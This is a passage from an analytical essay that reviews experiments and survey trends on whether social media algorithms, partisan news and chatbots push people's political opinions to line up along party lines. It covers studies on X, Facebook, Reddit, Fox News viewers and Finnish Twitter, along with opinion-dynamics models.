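The researchers also recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Switching the algorithm on increased participants' following of conservative activists by 0.18 SD and had no detectable effect on their following of liberal accounts. This also changed the chronological feed, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. Someone who returned to the chronological feed would therefore still have seen many posts from accounts they had found through the algorithm.

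Long-time users of the algorithmic feed had presumably gone through this process years earlier. The raw averages for the four groups fit that explanation well.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for Republican priorities, out of 100 | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
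| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people held about the same opinions as those who had used it all along, but seven weeks off it did not change people's opinions. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the published estimates imply that chance would produce a difference this large in size between the two effects less than one time in a hundred.

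However, the only randomised comparisons are between the first two columns and between the last two. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might differ in personality. For example, people who like to control what they see might choose the chronological feed and also react more strongly to losing it. The evidence on following is also thinner than the evidence on opinions, covering only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Because the researchers randomly assigned feeds but not whom people followed, they can't show that following activists caused the change in opinion.

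### Several opinions moved, with several possible causes

On X, views on Trump, Ukraine and national priorities all moved in a conservative direction. This resembles the spread of persuasion that people worry about, but the feed contained posts about all these subjects. Because it had no target issue, there is no non-target issue on which to look for spillover and no way to calculate a spillover ratio.

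At least three processes could have produced the same result. First, posts about Trump could have changed opinions about Trump while posts about Ukraine separately changed opinions about Ukraine. Second, people who became more sympathetic to Trump might then have adopted a view of the war that seemed to go with it, which would be spillover. Third, a user who follows an activist because of a post about crime will soon see the same activist's posts about Ukraine. In that case, as in the earlier example of a recommender that matched users to creators, neither of the user's opinions has to affect the other.

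The effect sizes are weak evidence against spillover as the main cause. If only the posts about Ukraine changed opinions, and they moved opinions on Ukraine by 0.12 SD, then even the 28 per cent spillover ratio from the experiment on conspiracy theories would have moved the other opinions by only about 0.03 SD. Those opinions moved by 0.08 and 0.11 SD. Direct exposure on each subject is therefore a more likely explanation, or else a change in something very general, such as trust in conservative sources. But 0.03 SD lies inside the 95 per cent intervals for both effects, so spillover could still be the main cause.

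Gauthier and colleagues also asked about priorities and current events, whereas most of the earlier experiments measured policy opinions. A person's priorities are the issues they think matter most, and two people can both put immigration first while wanting opposite policies. The results therefore don't show whether the feed changed people's positions on issues such as taxes or abortion.

It seems unlikely that people first became Republicans and then adopted Republican opinions, because their partisanship didn't change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

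### How pressure in one direction can sort people

Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and Independents accounted for the rightward effects of X's algorithm, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This matters because an equal shift among all users would not have made opinions more correlated. The researchers caution that the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably. But the effect on views of the Trump investigations also seems to have come mainly from Trump's more loyal supporters.

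Differences in exposure don't obviously explain why Democrats' opinions moved less. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent) than for Republicans and Independents (from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent). But the algorithm also favoured activists from each user's own side, so the most prominent conservative voices may still have reached mostly people who were ready to agree with them.

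A rough calculation shows how an unequal response could make the public more sorted even if nobody moves to the left. Suppose half of the users are Democrats who don't move, and the other half move 0.2 SD to the right on each of two issues. The average effect is then 0.1 SD, about what the experiment found. If party initially correlates at 0.50 with each opinion and the two opinions correlate at 0.30, the correlation with party rises to 0.57 and the correlation between the two opinions rises to 0.37.

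The effect on the country would be much smaller, because only about 21 per cent of US adults say they use X, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). If all of them had gone through the same shift, the correlation between the two opinions among all adults would have risen from 0.30 to about 0.32.

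Gauthier and colleagues have published their anonymised survey data, so anyone could check whether views on Trump and Ukraine became more correlated among the people who switched the algorithm on. The result would probably be inconclusive, because with about 600 people in each group, the chance of detecting a rise in the correlation from 0.30 to 0.37 is only about 28 per cent.

The null result on partisanship and affective polarisation is also less informative than it looks. The estimate is very precise, but the sample sizes imply that it excludes Independents. More than two-thirds of the people included were Democrats, whose opinions barely moved, so a change in warmth among Republicans alone would have been harder to detect.

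The direction of the shift might be different elsewhere, or even on X today. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes whatever gets attention, which in this case happened to be more conservative. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a later study in which X's algorithm favoured posts that provoke anger and showed more of them to Democrats. Feeds that angered both sides could produce more sorting than the feed in the 2023 experiment.

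### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Earlier experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found no significant political effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of both platforms from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. The switch did not significantly change issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

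This is the same kind of change as switching off the algorithm on X, and it also had no detectable effect. If the asymmetry on X also exists on Facebook, the algorithm may have influenced users before the Meta study began, even though three months without it made no detectable difference to them.

A second Meta experiment comes closer to a test of sorting. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 people. For three months, Facebook showed a random half of them fewer posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, which cut the share of such posts from 54 to 36 per cent. Posts from sources with the opposite leaning rose from 21 to 28 per cent, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference.

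One outcome was how ideologically consistent people's positions were across issues. Someone on the left scores high if they take left-wing positions on every issue, and lower if some of their positions are right-wing. If posts from like-minded people teach users their side's full set of opinions, showing users fewer of those posts should lower this score, but it made no measurable difference. Nyhan and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarisation or on how extreme people's ideology was, and none of their 272 subgroup tests was significant after correction.

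The data make it unlikely that the experiment changed issue consistency by more than about 0.1 SD. In the opening section's example, moving people 0.1 SD away from their own side on one issue reduced the correlation between two issues from 0.30 to 0.22. The experiment is therefore evidence against a fall of roughly that size, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.28 could have gone undetected.

The persistence of followed accounts can't easily explain this null result, because the experiment reduced posts from friends and Pages that users had chosen. The change may have been too small. Participants in the control group saw about 143 like-minded posts a day, and those in the treatment group saw about 92. Only around 7 per cent of what a typical Facebook user saw was political, so the treatment may have removed no more than three or four like-minded political posts a day. Gauthier and colleagues classified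 almost half of all posts on X as political. People in the treatment group also clicked on, liked or shared a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they still saw.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because increasing it seemed harder to justify ethically. They point out that an increase might polarise people more than a decrease depolarises them, but their experiment can't show whether it does.

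### Hostile posts and feelings about the other party

Researchers have changed affective polarisation more successfully when they selected posts by tone. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reranked people's X feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. The study, which *Science* later published, included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024.

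For some participants, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that exposure fell by 91 per cent. After a week, they rated the opposing party's supporters 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than a control group did. For other participants, the extension added hostile posts that matched their politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent, and they rated their opponents 2.5 points colder. Neither effect differed detectably between Democrats and Republicans, and about three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any impact on their experience.

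The smaller change in exposure affected feelings at least as much as the larger one. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding content matters more than removing it, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. The 95 per cent interval for the cooling effect runs from 0.2 to 4.8 points. Still, removing posts can affect warmth, so Gauthier and colleagues' null result from switching off the algorithm doesn't extend to every way of changing a feed.

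*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a much longer experiment. It tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants for six months around the 2024 election. Together, the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and cut the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100, as people became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Two algorithms had significant effects by themselves. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

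Of the five algorithms, Challenging Stereotypes is the most relevant to sorting. It replaced political posts with ones in which liberals expressed typically conservative views or conservatives expressed typically liberal ones. Regularly seeing such posts might weaken people's sense of which opinions belong together. The algorithm had no significant effect on affective polarisation, though the estimate was in the direction of a reduction, and it made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse. Stray and colleagues report effects on hostility, empathy, knowledge and time spent online, but they don't report effects on opinions about policy, so it is unknown whether the posts made people's own views less predictable.

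The effects of such algorithms might be larger than this experiment suggests. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. It also changed what participants saw without giving politicians and influencers any reason to post differently. A platform that made the same change for everyone would also change those incentives, and experiments on individual users can't measure that effect.

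Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could test feeds there without modifying an existing algorithm. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 partisans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement-based algorithms of the major platforms, one was chronological, and the third made politically extreme users less prominent. According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed amplified toxic and moralised political posts, and the redesigned feed reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers were mainly interested in how users perceive other people's political behaviour. Those perceptions could affect sorting in the long run, but the experiment doesn't test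 this.

Nobody has directly compared the feeds that changed opinions with those that changed warmth toward opponents. One simple explanation is that a feed's political slant may affect what people think about issues, while its hostility affects how they feel about opponents. If so, a platform could remove the insults from a one-sided feed without changing how closely its users' opinions follow party lines.

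### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Television allows a stronger experiment of the same kind, because a channel can replace most of a person's political news. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had run the door-to-door experiment on transgender rights, recruited 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the researchers paid 304 of the viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and this group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week. The experiment lasted 30 days, according to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, so they watched about 25 hours each on average, whereas a typical persuasive conversation with a chatbot lasts less than ten minutes.

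The participants reported watching 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92 per cent were Republicans, according to *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Some nevertheless came to believe that Trump could have handled the Covid pandemic better. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published study, attributes this to how much new information they received. Channels on opposite sides often report different facts, and enough unfamiliar facts can overcome people's tendency to dismiss what they don't want to hear.

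Moving Republicans toward the other side narrows the gap between the parties, much as a chatbot does when it argues against each user's view. That shift doesn't show that one opinion changed another, because the channels' selective reporting, which Broockman and Kalla call "partisan coverage filtering", affects many subjects at once. Kalla pointed out that CNN does it too. According to CJR, Fox News covered the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN did. Changing channels therefore gives viewers more information about some issues and less about others.

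Researchers could use this unevenness by counting how much each channel covered each issue, then looking for changes in opinion on issues that neither channel mentioned. Such changes couldn't come from coverage of those issues, so they would be much better evidence of spillover than a general shift in opinion. The same method could work with recorded feeds from X, although Gauthier and colleagues have feeds from the end of their experiment for only 599 people.

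### Changing a feed on one issue

A cleaner test would change only the posts about a single issue. For example, researchers could test whether posts about gun control affect opinions on policing, a closely related issue, and on taxes, a distant one. They could randomly assign people to see extra posts in favour of gun control, extra posts against it, or the same number of extra posts about gardening. Everyone would answer questions about guns, policing and taxes before and after.

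Most of the tools for this already exist. Stray and colleagues' software inserted news posts into people's feeds, matched to each user's interests. In *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues describe a mobile app that shows people their X feed while muting chosen accounts or keywords. They used it for 28 days to block either all political content or only posts involving political leaders. Muting words about one policy would be a small technical change, although a keyword filter would miss some posts and a language model would probably do better.

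An inserted post that says "liberals are coming for your guns and your money" brings in taxes and party identity along with guns. Researchers would have to exclude such posts from the main test, then perhaps show them to a separate group. If opinions on taxes moved only in that group, the posts would have changed them directly, not by changing minds about guns.

Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest another way persuasion could spread between issues. Someone who likes a post about guns may follow its author and then see the author's posts about taxes. The software could hide newly followed accounts' posts on other issues from half of the participants and show them to the rest. Any extra change in views on taxes among those who see the posts would measure how much persuasion spreads through followed accounts, which could be the most important route in ordinary life.

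To test sorting as well, the researchers could show another group only the posts about guns that match the usual position of each person's party. They would then compare how strongly opinions on guns and taxes correlate in that group and in the gardening group. They could use the groups who see posts for or against gun control regardless of party to test whether one-sided pressure produces spillover without sorting. Assigning equal numbers of people to each side would also reduce the ethical problem, because the experiment as a whole wouldn't push public opinion in either direction.

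The main obstacle to measuring spillover is sample size. Suppose the extra posts move opinion on guns by 0.12 SD, as much as X's algorithm moved the combined measure of political opinions. If the spillover ratio for policing is 28 per cent, opinion on policing moves by 0.034 SD. Detecting this reliably takes about 7,000 people per group, assuming that answers before and after the experiment correlate at 0.7. Nyhan and colleagues had almost 12,000 per group, so an experiment run with a platform's help could recruit enough people. Independent researchers would struggle to do so, especially if many participants drop out, as about half did in Jaidka and colleagues' study. If the ratio for taxes is only 1.4 per cent, as in the op-ed study, the experiment would need nearly 3 million people per group.

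## What opinion trends and platform data show about sorting

Detecting spillover from a feed could take millions of participants, but sorting is much easier to measure because pollsters have surveyed Americans nationally on political issues for decades. Sorting has increased a good deal over that time, and most of the increase happened before ChatGPT was released.

### Party first, then other issues

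Baldassarri and Gelman used 47 questions on the economy, civil rights, morality and foreign policy from the American National Election Studies, covering 1972 to 2004. Because interviewers rarely asked all of them in the same year, the researchers calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of questions in every year that included both, then estimated the average level and trend.

| Correlation between | Average | Change per decade |
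|---|---|---|
| An issue and party | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| An issue and calling oneself liberal or conservative | 0.22 | +0.04 |
| Two issues | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Two issues in the same area, such as the economy | 0.23 | +0.02 |
| Two issues in different areas | 0.12 | +0.02 |

Over 32 years, the correlation between Americans' positions on issues and their party rose by about 0.16, while the correlation between their positions on two different issues rose by only about 0.06. Views on moral issues such as abortion and gay rights were almost uncorrelated with party in the early 1970s, but the correlation then grew by 0.08 per decade. The richest third of Americans became more consistent in their views on civil rights and moral issues, while the poorest third changed much less.

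Even in 2004, few people held views that matched their party across several issues. About 40 per cent of respondents were Republicans, but only 6 per cent of all respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative and took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

Later surveys gave a different result. According to the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy found in a 2021 paper that Americans were increasingly lining up their positions on different issues with each other and with their party. Daniel DellaPosta, who had worked on the latte simulations, argued in 2020 that alignment had spread like an oil spill to issues that used to cut across political lines. Abramowitz, in *Peak Polarization?*, found that by 2020 a single liberal–conservative dimension largely explained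 ordinary Americans' policy preferences.

The newest series, which runs to 2024, comes from *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026). It uses 14 questions from ten rounds of the same election surveys. For each round, an algorithm divided respondents into two groups so that answers within each group were as similar as possible. The researchers then measured "separation", the average distance between the two groups' mean answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm does not use party labels, so a voter who switches party without changing any opinions does not affect the result.

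Separation between the left-leaning and right-leaning groups rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024. It was roughly flat until 2008, climbed until 2020, and then fell slightly. In 1988 the two groups had almost the same average position on abortion, but people with right-leaning views on other issues now tend to want tighter restrictions. The groups moved apart on all 14 questions, though on half of them both moved in the same direction at different speeds. According to the University of Cambridge, the left-leaning group was 31.5 per cent more socially liberal in 2024 than in 1988, while the right-leaning group was only 2.8 per cent more conservative.

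Separation between the groups can rise because answers to different questions become more correlated or because people take more extreme positions, and both seem to have happened. People remained about as spread out around their own group's average, so if the groups moved apart, the total spread of answers must have grown. Suppose answers had a standard deviation of 0.32 in 1988 and every pair of questions was equally correlated. The standard deviation would then have risen to about 0.35, and the average correlation from roughly 0.12 to 0.37. This conversion is crude. Several of the 14 questions are also closely related, so the correlation between issues as distant as abortion and taxes is probably lower than the average.

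### How much came before feeds and chatbots

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't have caused a rise that ended in 2020. The slight fall between 2020 and 2024 is a single data point, and most people had barely started using chatbots by then, so it doesn't show that chatbots reduce sorting.

Social media feeds are harder to rule out as a cause. Opinions were becoming more aligned with party for three decades before Facebook existed, so that kind of sorting can happen without social media. But separation rose fastest between 2008 and 2020, when social media was spreading. Those years also included a financial crisis, the first Black president and Donald Trump's first term. Five of the 14 questions are about inequality between Black and white Americans, so changes in the debate about race could account for some of the rise.

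Comparing age groups is a better test. If social media were the main cause, polarisation should have grown fastest among young people, who joined the platforms first. A VoxEU column on American polarisation cites work by Levi Boxell and co-authors showing that since 1996 it has grown at least as quickly among older people. This is evidence against social media being the main cause, but it could still have some effect, since older people can hear about online arguments from television or from politicians who use X heavily. Boxell's research also covers polarisation broadly, including hostility between parties, so it doesn't directly show which age group's opinions became more correlated.

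Polarisation trends also differ between countries, although people in many of them use much the same platforms. Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared affective polarisation in 12 wealthy countries over four decades. It grew most in the United States, grew less in five countries and fell in the other six. Young and colleagues found that separation on issues in 76 countries rose by an average of 0.0008 a year between 1999 and 2022, about a fifth of the American rate since 1988. Disagreement within the groups also increased, so there was no clear worldwide rise in polarisation. The international surveys asked different questions from the American ones, so the comparison of rates is rough.

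A feed could still have a large effect in one country and a small one in another. In a country with only two big parties, for example, a feed that favours political content may keep showing people the same two sets of opinions. The field experiment on X showed that an algorithm can shift opinions on several issues within weeks, but the trends suggest that something else caused most of the sorting.

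### Taking positions from the party

The main alternative to spillover as an explanation for sorting is that people learn their party leaders' positions and adopt them. Democrats and Republicans in Congress began to move apart in the early 1970s. In a 2009 book, Matthew Levendusky argued that this made it easier for voters to see what each party stood for, and that voters then brought their own views into line with their party's.

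In a 2012 book, Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, to examine whether voters' opinions or their choice of candidate changed first. When voters learned during a campaign where the candidates stood on an issue, they more often changed their opinion to match their candidate's than switched to the candidate who agreed with them.

Party cues and spillover can both make people's views on different issues more correlated, but they should leave different patterns. The last column of the table shows what happens among people who support the same party.

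| What people do | Issues and party | Two issues | Two issues, within a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change party to fit their existing opinions | Rises | No change | Falls |
| Adopt their party's position on each issue separately | Rises | Rises slightly | No change |
| Move in different directions on one issue, then carry the change over to another | May not change | Rises | Rises |

Baldassarri and Gelman's estimates fit the second row best. Their trends imply that the average correlation between an issue and party rose from about 0.09 in 1972 to 0.25 in 2004. If party were the only thing connecting two issues, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with party, and would have risen by 0.05, from $0.09^2\approx0.01$ to $0.25^2\approx0.06$. The actual increase was about 0.06. With party held constant, the correlation between two issues rose only from about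 0.11 to 0.13.

Baldassarri and Gelman favour an explanation closer to the first row, in which people kept their opinions and changed their party labels. That would explain why party sorting grew so much faster than issue alignment, but not the small rise in the correlation between issues. Some people probably changed party while others changed their opinions.

Their results also show that correlations between opinions on different issues rose by 0.02 per decade, both within areas such as the economy and between areas. The survey experiments suggest that spillover, where it exists, is strongest between closely related issues, so it should have raised correlations most within areas. The equal rise is what would happen if party were influencing opinions on everything.

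The evidence against a pure party-cue account comes from people who support the same party. Republican voters became more consistent on economic and civil rights issues between 1972 and 2004, and Democratic voters somewhat more consistent on moral ones. This could be spillover between related issues, but opinions would also correlate among Republicans if attentive ones picked up the party's position on every issue and inattentive ones picked up none. Democrats became less consistent on economic and civil rights issues, which is hard to explain either way. DellaPosta found that the growing importance of party and ideology explained only part of the broader alignment in later data. Spillover or social pressure to be consistent could explain some of the rest.

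A party reversal on a single issue would better distinguish the two accounts. If a party that has always supported free trade suddenly backed tariffs, without changing its position on immigration or foreign aid, supporters who follow cues should move on trade alone. If changes of opinion spread, some of those who move on trade should later move on the related issues too. Researchers would have to interview the same people before and after the reversal, because ordinary repeated surveys use a new sample each time and can't show whether any individual moved on both. Even then, researchers couldn't be certain that one change caused the other, because the same thing might have changed someone's mind about both tariffs and foreign aid.

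### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Online discussion gives more direct evidence about the period when people started using chatbots. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier, to allow for seasonal changes.

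The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on its phrases. They derived the scores from 2021 speeches in Congress, where Democrats were more likely to say "gun violence" and Republicans more likely to say "gas prices". They classified commenters as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by the average score of their comments between June and December 2021.

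Relative to the previous year's pattern, liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after the launch, and conservative-leaning authors' comments became 0.0026 more conservative. Both shifts are statistically significant but smaller than 0.1 SD. Wang and colleagues say a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most partisan 30 per cent on its side, but most comments score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift changes a comment's rank a lot.

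The estimates also don't show that anyone became more partisan after ChatGPT appeared. Adding up the published coefficients gives the average score in each period, relative to autumn 2021:

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
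| December 2022–February 2023, after the launch | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Positive numbers mean a conservative shift. The two groups' scores hardly changed when ChatGPT came out. The whole effect comes from the comparison year, when both groups drifted toward the middle after November. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from the earlier pattern rather than the groups moving further apart, but still conclude that ChatGPT increased polarisation.

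The drift in the comparison year is probably a side effect of how the study classified authors. For example, someone who rarely posts might write about gun violence in October 2021. That one comment gets them classified as "liberal-leaning" and also counts toward the group's average for that autumn. When they write about something else in December, their score returns to zero. No such drop should occur a year later, because the comments used to classify them were posted long before.

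One of the researchers' checks supports this explanation. They pretended that ChatGPT had launched six months earlier, which moved the dividing line in the comparison year to 30 May 2021. Just after that date, liberal-leaning authors became 0.0033 more liberal and conservative-leaning authors 0.0018 more conservative. The classification period began on 1 June, so authors looked more partisan when it started and less partisan when it ended. The apparent effect of ChatGPT was also about four times as large among less active authors, whose classification depends on fewer comments and is more likely to be due to chance.

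Writing style is another possible explanation. Longer comments have more chances to include a partisan phrase, so people who used ChatGPT to write longer ones could have looked more partisan without expressing stronger views. Less active authors' comments did become about three words longer relative to the comparison year, but almost all of that difference came from the comparison year itself. Across the launch, their average length changed by less than a fifth of a word, so length doesn't explain the result. There was also little sign that these authors had started using ChatGPT, since AI-detection software rated their comments slightly more likely to be human after the launch.

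Wang and colleagues treated the 30 per cent of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, and found that these replies shifted toward the political slant of whatever they were replying to. They suggest that this is sycophancy, but style may explain it instead. These comments are also longer, and a long reply is more likely to repeat phrases from the original post. A long reply attacking "voter ID laws" gets a conservative score because it uses a Republican phrase. The researchers compared these replies with each author's average before the launch, but equally long replies from before the launch would be a fairer comparison. The phrase scores are also a weak guide to political meaning, as they correlate at no more than about 0.03 with any of seven other computer measures of slant.

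The evidence for a fall in hostility is stronger. On both sides, hostility scores fell by about 0.004 (roughly 0.03 SD) more than in the comparison year, and nearly all of this drop happened after ChatGPT's launch. Toxicity also fell, but the change was smaller and only marginally significant. Comments that looked human became less hostile too, and the researchers think this might be because polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's tone.

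The 2022 midterm elections are at least as good an explanation for the drop in hostility as ChatGPT. Americans voted on 8 November, so the three months before ChatGPT's launch covered the end of a campaign, while the same months of 2021 had no national election. People may have calmed down after the vote. Wang and colleagues tested whether the midterms affected the partisan slant of comments, but not whether they affected hostility.

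A forum can also become less hostile without becoming less polarised. Conservative-leaning commenters' hostility fell by almost the same amount when they replied to fellow conservatives (0.0058) as when they replied to liberals (0.0055). If hostility falls equally toward both sides, affective polarisation doesn't change. The study can't measure sorting between issues either, because each comment gets only one score, whether it is about guns, taxes or both.

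### Climate politics in Finland

Data from Finland show how much alignment can depend on an election. *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (Chen, Balloum and colleagues, 2020) uses Finnish Twitter posts from March to July 2019, a period that included Finland's parliamentary election on 14 April and its European Parliament election on 26 May. The study covers five issues (climate, immigration, social security, economic policy and education) and six parties.

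For each topic, the researchers linked accounts that had retweeted each other, because people mostly retweet posts they agree with. An algorithm then split the accounts into two groups with as few links between them as possible. They measured alignment by how well an account's group on one topic predicted its group on another, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

In one example, the score was 0.16 for climate and economic policy and 0.51 for climate and immigration. If the two groups on each topic were equal in size, accounts would fall on the matching side 73 per cent of the time at a score of 0.16 and 89 per cent of the time at 0.51. These rates are equivalent to correlations of about 0.46 and 0.79, far above the average correlation between issues in American surveys, partly because Finnish Twitter users were unusually young, urban and interested in politics.

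Climate aligned more strongly with parties than with other issues before, between and after the elections. Its strongest links were with the right-wing populist Finns Party, the Greens and the Left Alliance. After the elections, alignment with parties generally weakened, and alignment between issues dropped to almost nothing, except between climate and immigration, which remained strongly aligned throughout. The Finns Party and the Greens had taken opposing positions on both of these issues, while social security continued to divide people along older left–right lines.

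This pattern fits the party-cue account. The Social Democrats took a strong position on climate for the first time during the campaign, and Chen and colleagues think this is probably why opinions on the party and on climate lined up. Campaigns remind people which positions belong to which party, and once they end there is less reason to present those positions as a package. If a change in one opinion had led people to change another, it would be odd for most of the alignment to vanish within weeks while the issues stayed the same. However, the data start only six weeks before the first election, so they show alignment falling afterwards but not how much it had risen beforehand.

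Some of the fall could come from people leaving the conversation. The climate network shrank from 14,510 accounts before the first election to 6,058 after the second, and Chen and colleagues compared the networks in each period rather than tracking the opinions of the same people. Retweets also depend on who someone follows. A person who retweeted a Green politician on climate and immigration in April, then only on climate in June, may have held the same opinions throughout.

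## How simulated people differ from real users

Simulated people are a tempting substitute for real ones because researchers can rerun a simulation as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the past thirty years without social media to see whether Americans' opinions would have sorted anyway. Some simulated people are the rule-based agents of the earlier models, which follow an equation. Others are language models told to imitate somebody, such as a 45-year-old Republican with a college degree. Comparisons with human data suggest that both kinds often line up their opinions more easily than real people do.

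### Do people move away from opinions they dislike?

Many simulations of polarisation include repulsion, meaning that people move away from the opinions of those they dislike or strongly disagree with. As Mäs and Flache (2013) explain in *Differentiation without Distancing*, modellers usually justify this on the psychological grounds that agreeing with somebody you dislike is uncomfortable, and changing your opinion removes the discomfort. If people reacted to chatbots in this way, a chatbot that argued against its users would make them more extreme.

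*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments at the University of Groningen that tested for repulsion. In the first, 89 students gave their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. Each then saw one anonymous person's opinion on one issue and answered again, repeating this several times with new people and issues. On average, the students moved toward the other person's opinion, and they moved further when the disagreement was larger. The fitted curve implies a shift of about 2 points when the opinions were 20 points apart and about 17 points when they were 80 points apart.

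Some of this is probably the usual drift of extreme answers toward the middle when people answer again, because people with extreme opinions are also far from most other people. The analysis has no control group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion, so the drift could be masking a little repulsion.

The second experiment tried to make its 100 students dislike their partners. The students sometimes learned that their partner had betrayed them in a game, had chosen to send them an insulting message, or studied a different subject. After seeing the partner's opinion, 9 per cent of these students moved away from it and 33 per cent moved toward it, compared with 7 and 35 per cent without the attempt to create dislike. But the attempt lowered ratings of the partner only from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still slightly favourable. The students also did not know whether their partner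 belonged to a rival group. A Republican who knows that an argument comes from a Democrat might react differently.

Keijzer, Mas and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when people disagreed very strongly. They then put the measured strengths into a simulation of a social media site. If repulsion is strong, a less personalised feed should increase polarisation, because people see more opinions they strongly dislike and move further away from them. But with the measured values, a less personalised feed reduced polarisation. The same simulation would therefore support opposite advice to a platform depending on the assumed strength of repulsion, which illustrates Keijzer and colleagues' warning against drawing conclusions about society from uncalibrated models.

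### Biased weighing of arguments

Simulated people in Banisch and Olbrich's argument model accept an argument equally readily whether or not it supports their opinion. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, replaced this assumption with one based on an experiment on 1,078 Germans. Each participant read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity, such as coal or onshore wind. They rated how persuasive each argument was, and gave their opinion of the technology before and after reading. Supporters found the favourable arguments more persuasive, opponents found the unfavourable ones more persuasive, and the bias was strongest among people with extreme views.

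To see what this does to opinions, Banisch and Shamon imagined a person who knows of four arguments on each side and believes some of them. The person's opinion $o$ runs from −4 to +4, and $\beta$ is the strength of the bias. After reading all eight arguments, their opinion changes on average by

$$2\tanh\left(\frac{\beta o}{2}\right)-\frac{o}{2}$$

The second term moves people toward the middle, because most of the arguments they don't already believe favour the other side. The first term moves them outward, because they accept agreeable arguments more readily. With no bias, someone at +2 drops by a full point. They drop by about a quarter of a point when the bias $\beta$ is 0.4, and rise by a third of a point when it is 0.8. Near the middle of the scale, the two effects balance when $\beta$ is 0.5. A balanced set of arguments makes people more moderate below that value and more extreme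 above it.

A value of about 0.5 best fits the German data. It is lower for gas and biomass, and slightly higher for coal, wind and solar power, which Germans have argued about for longer.

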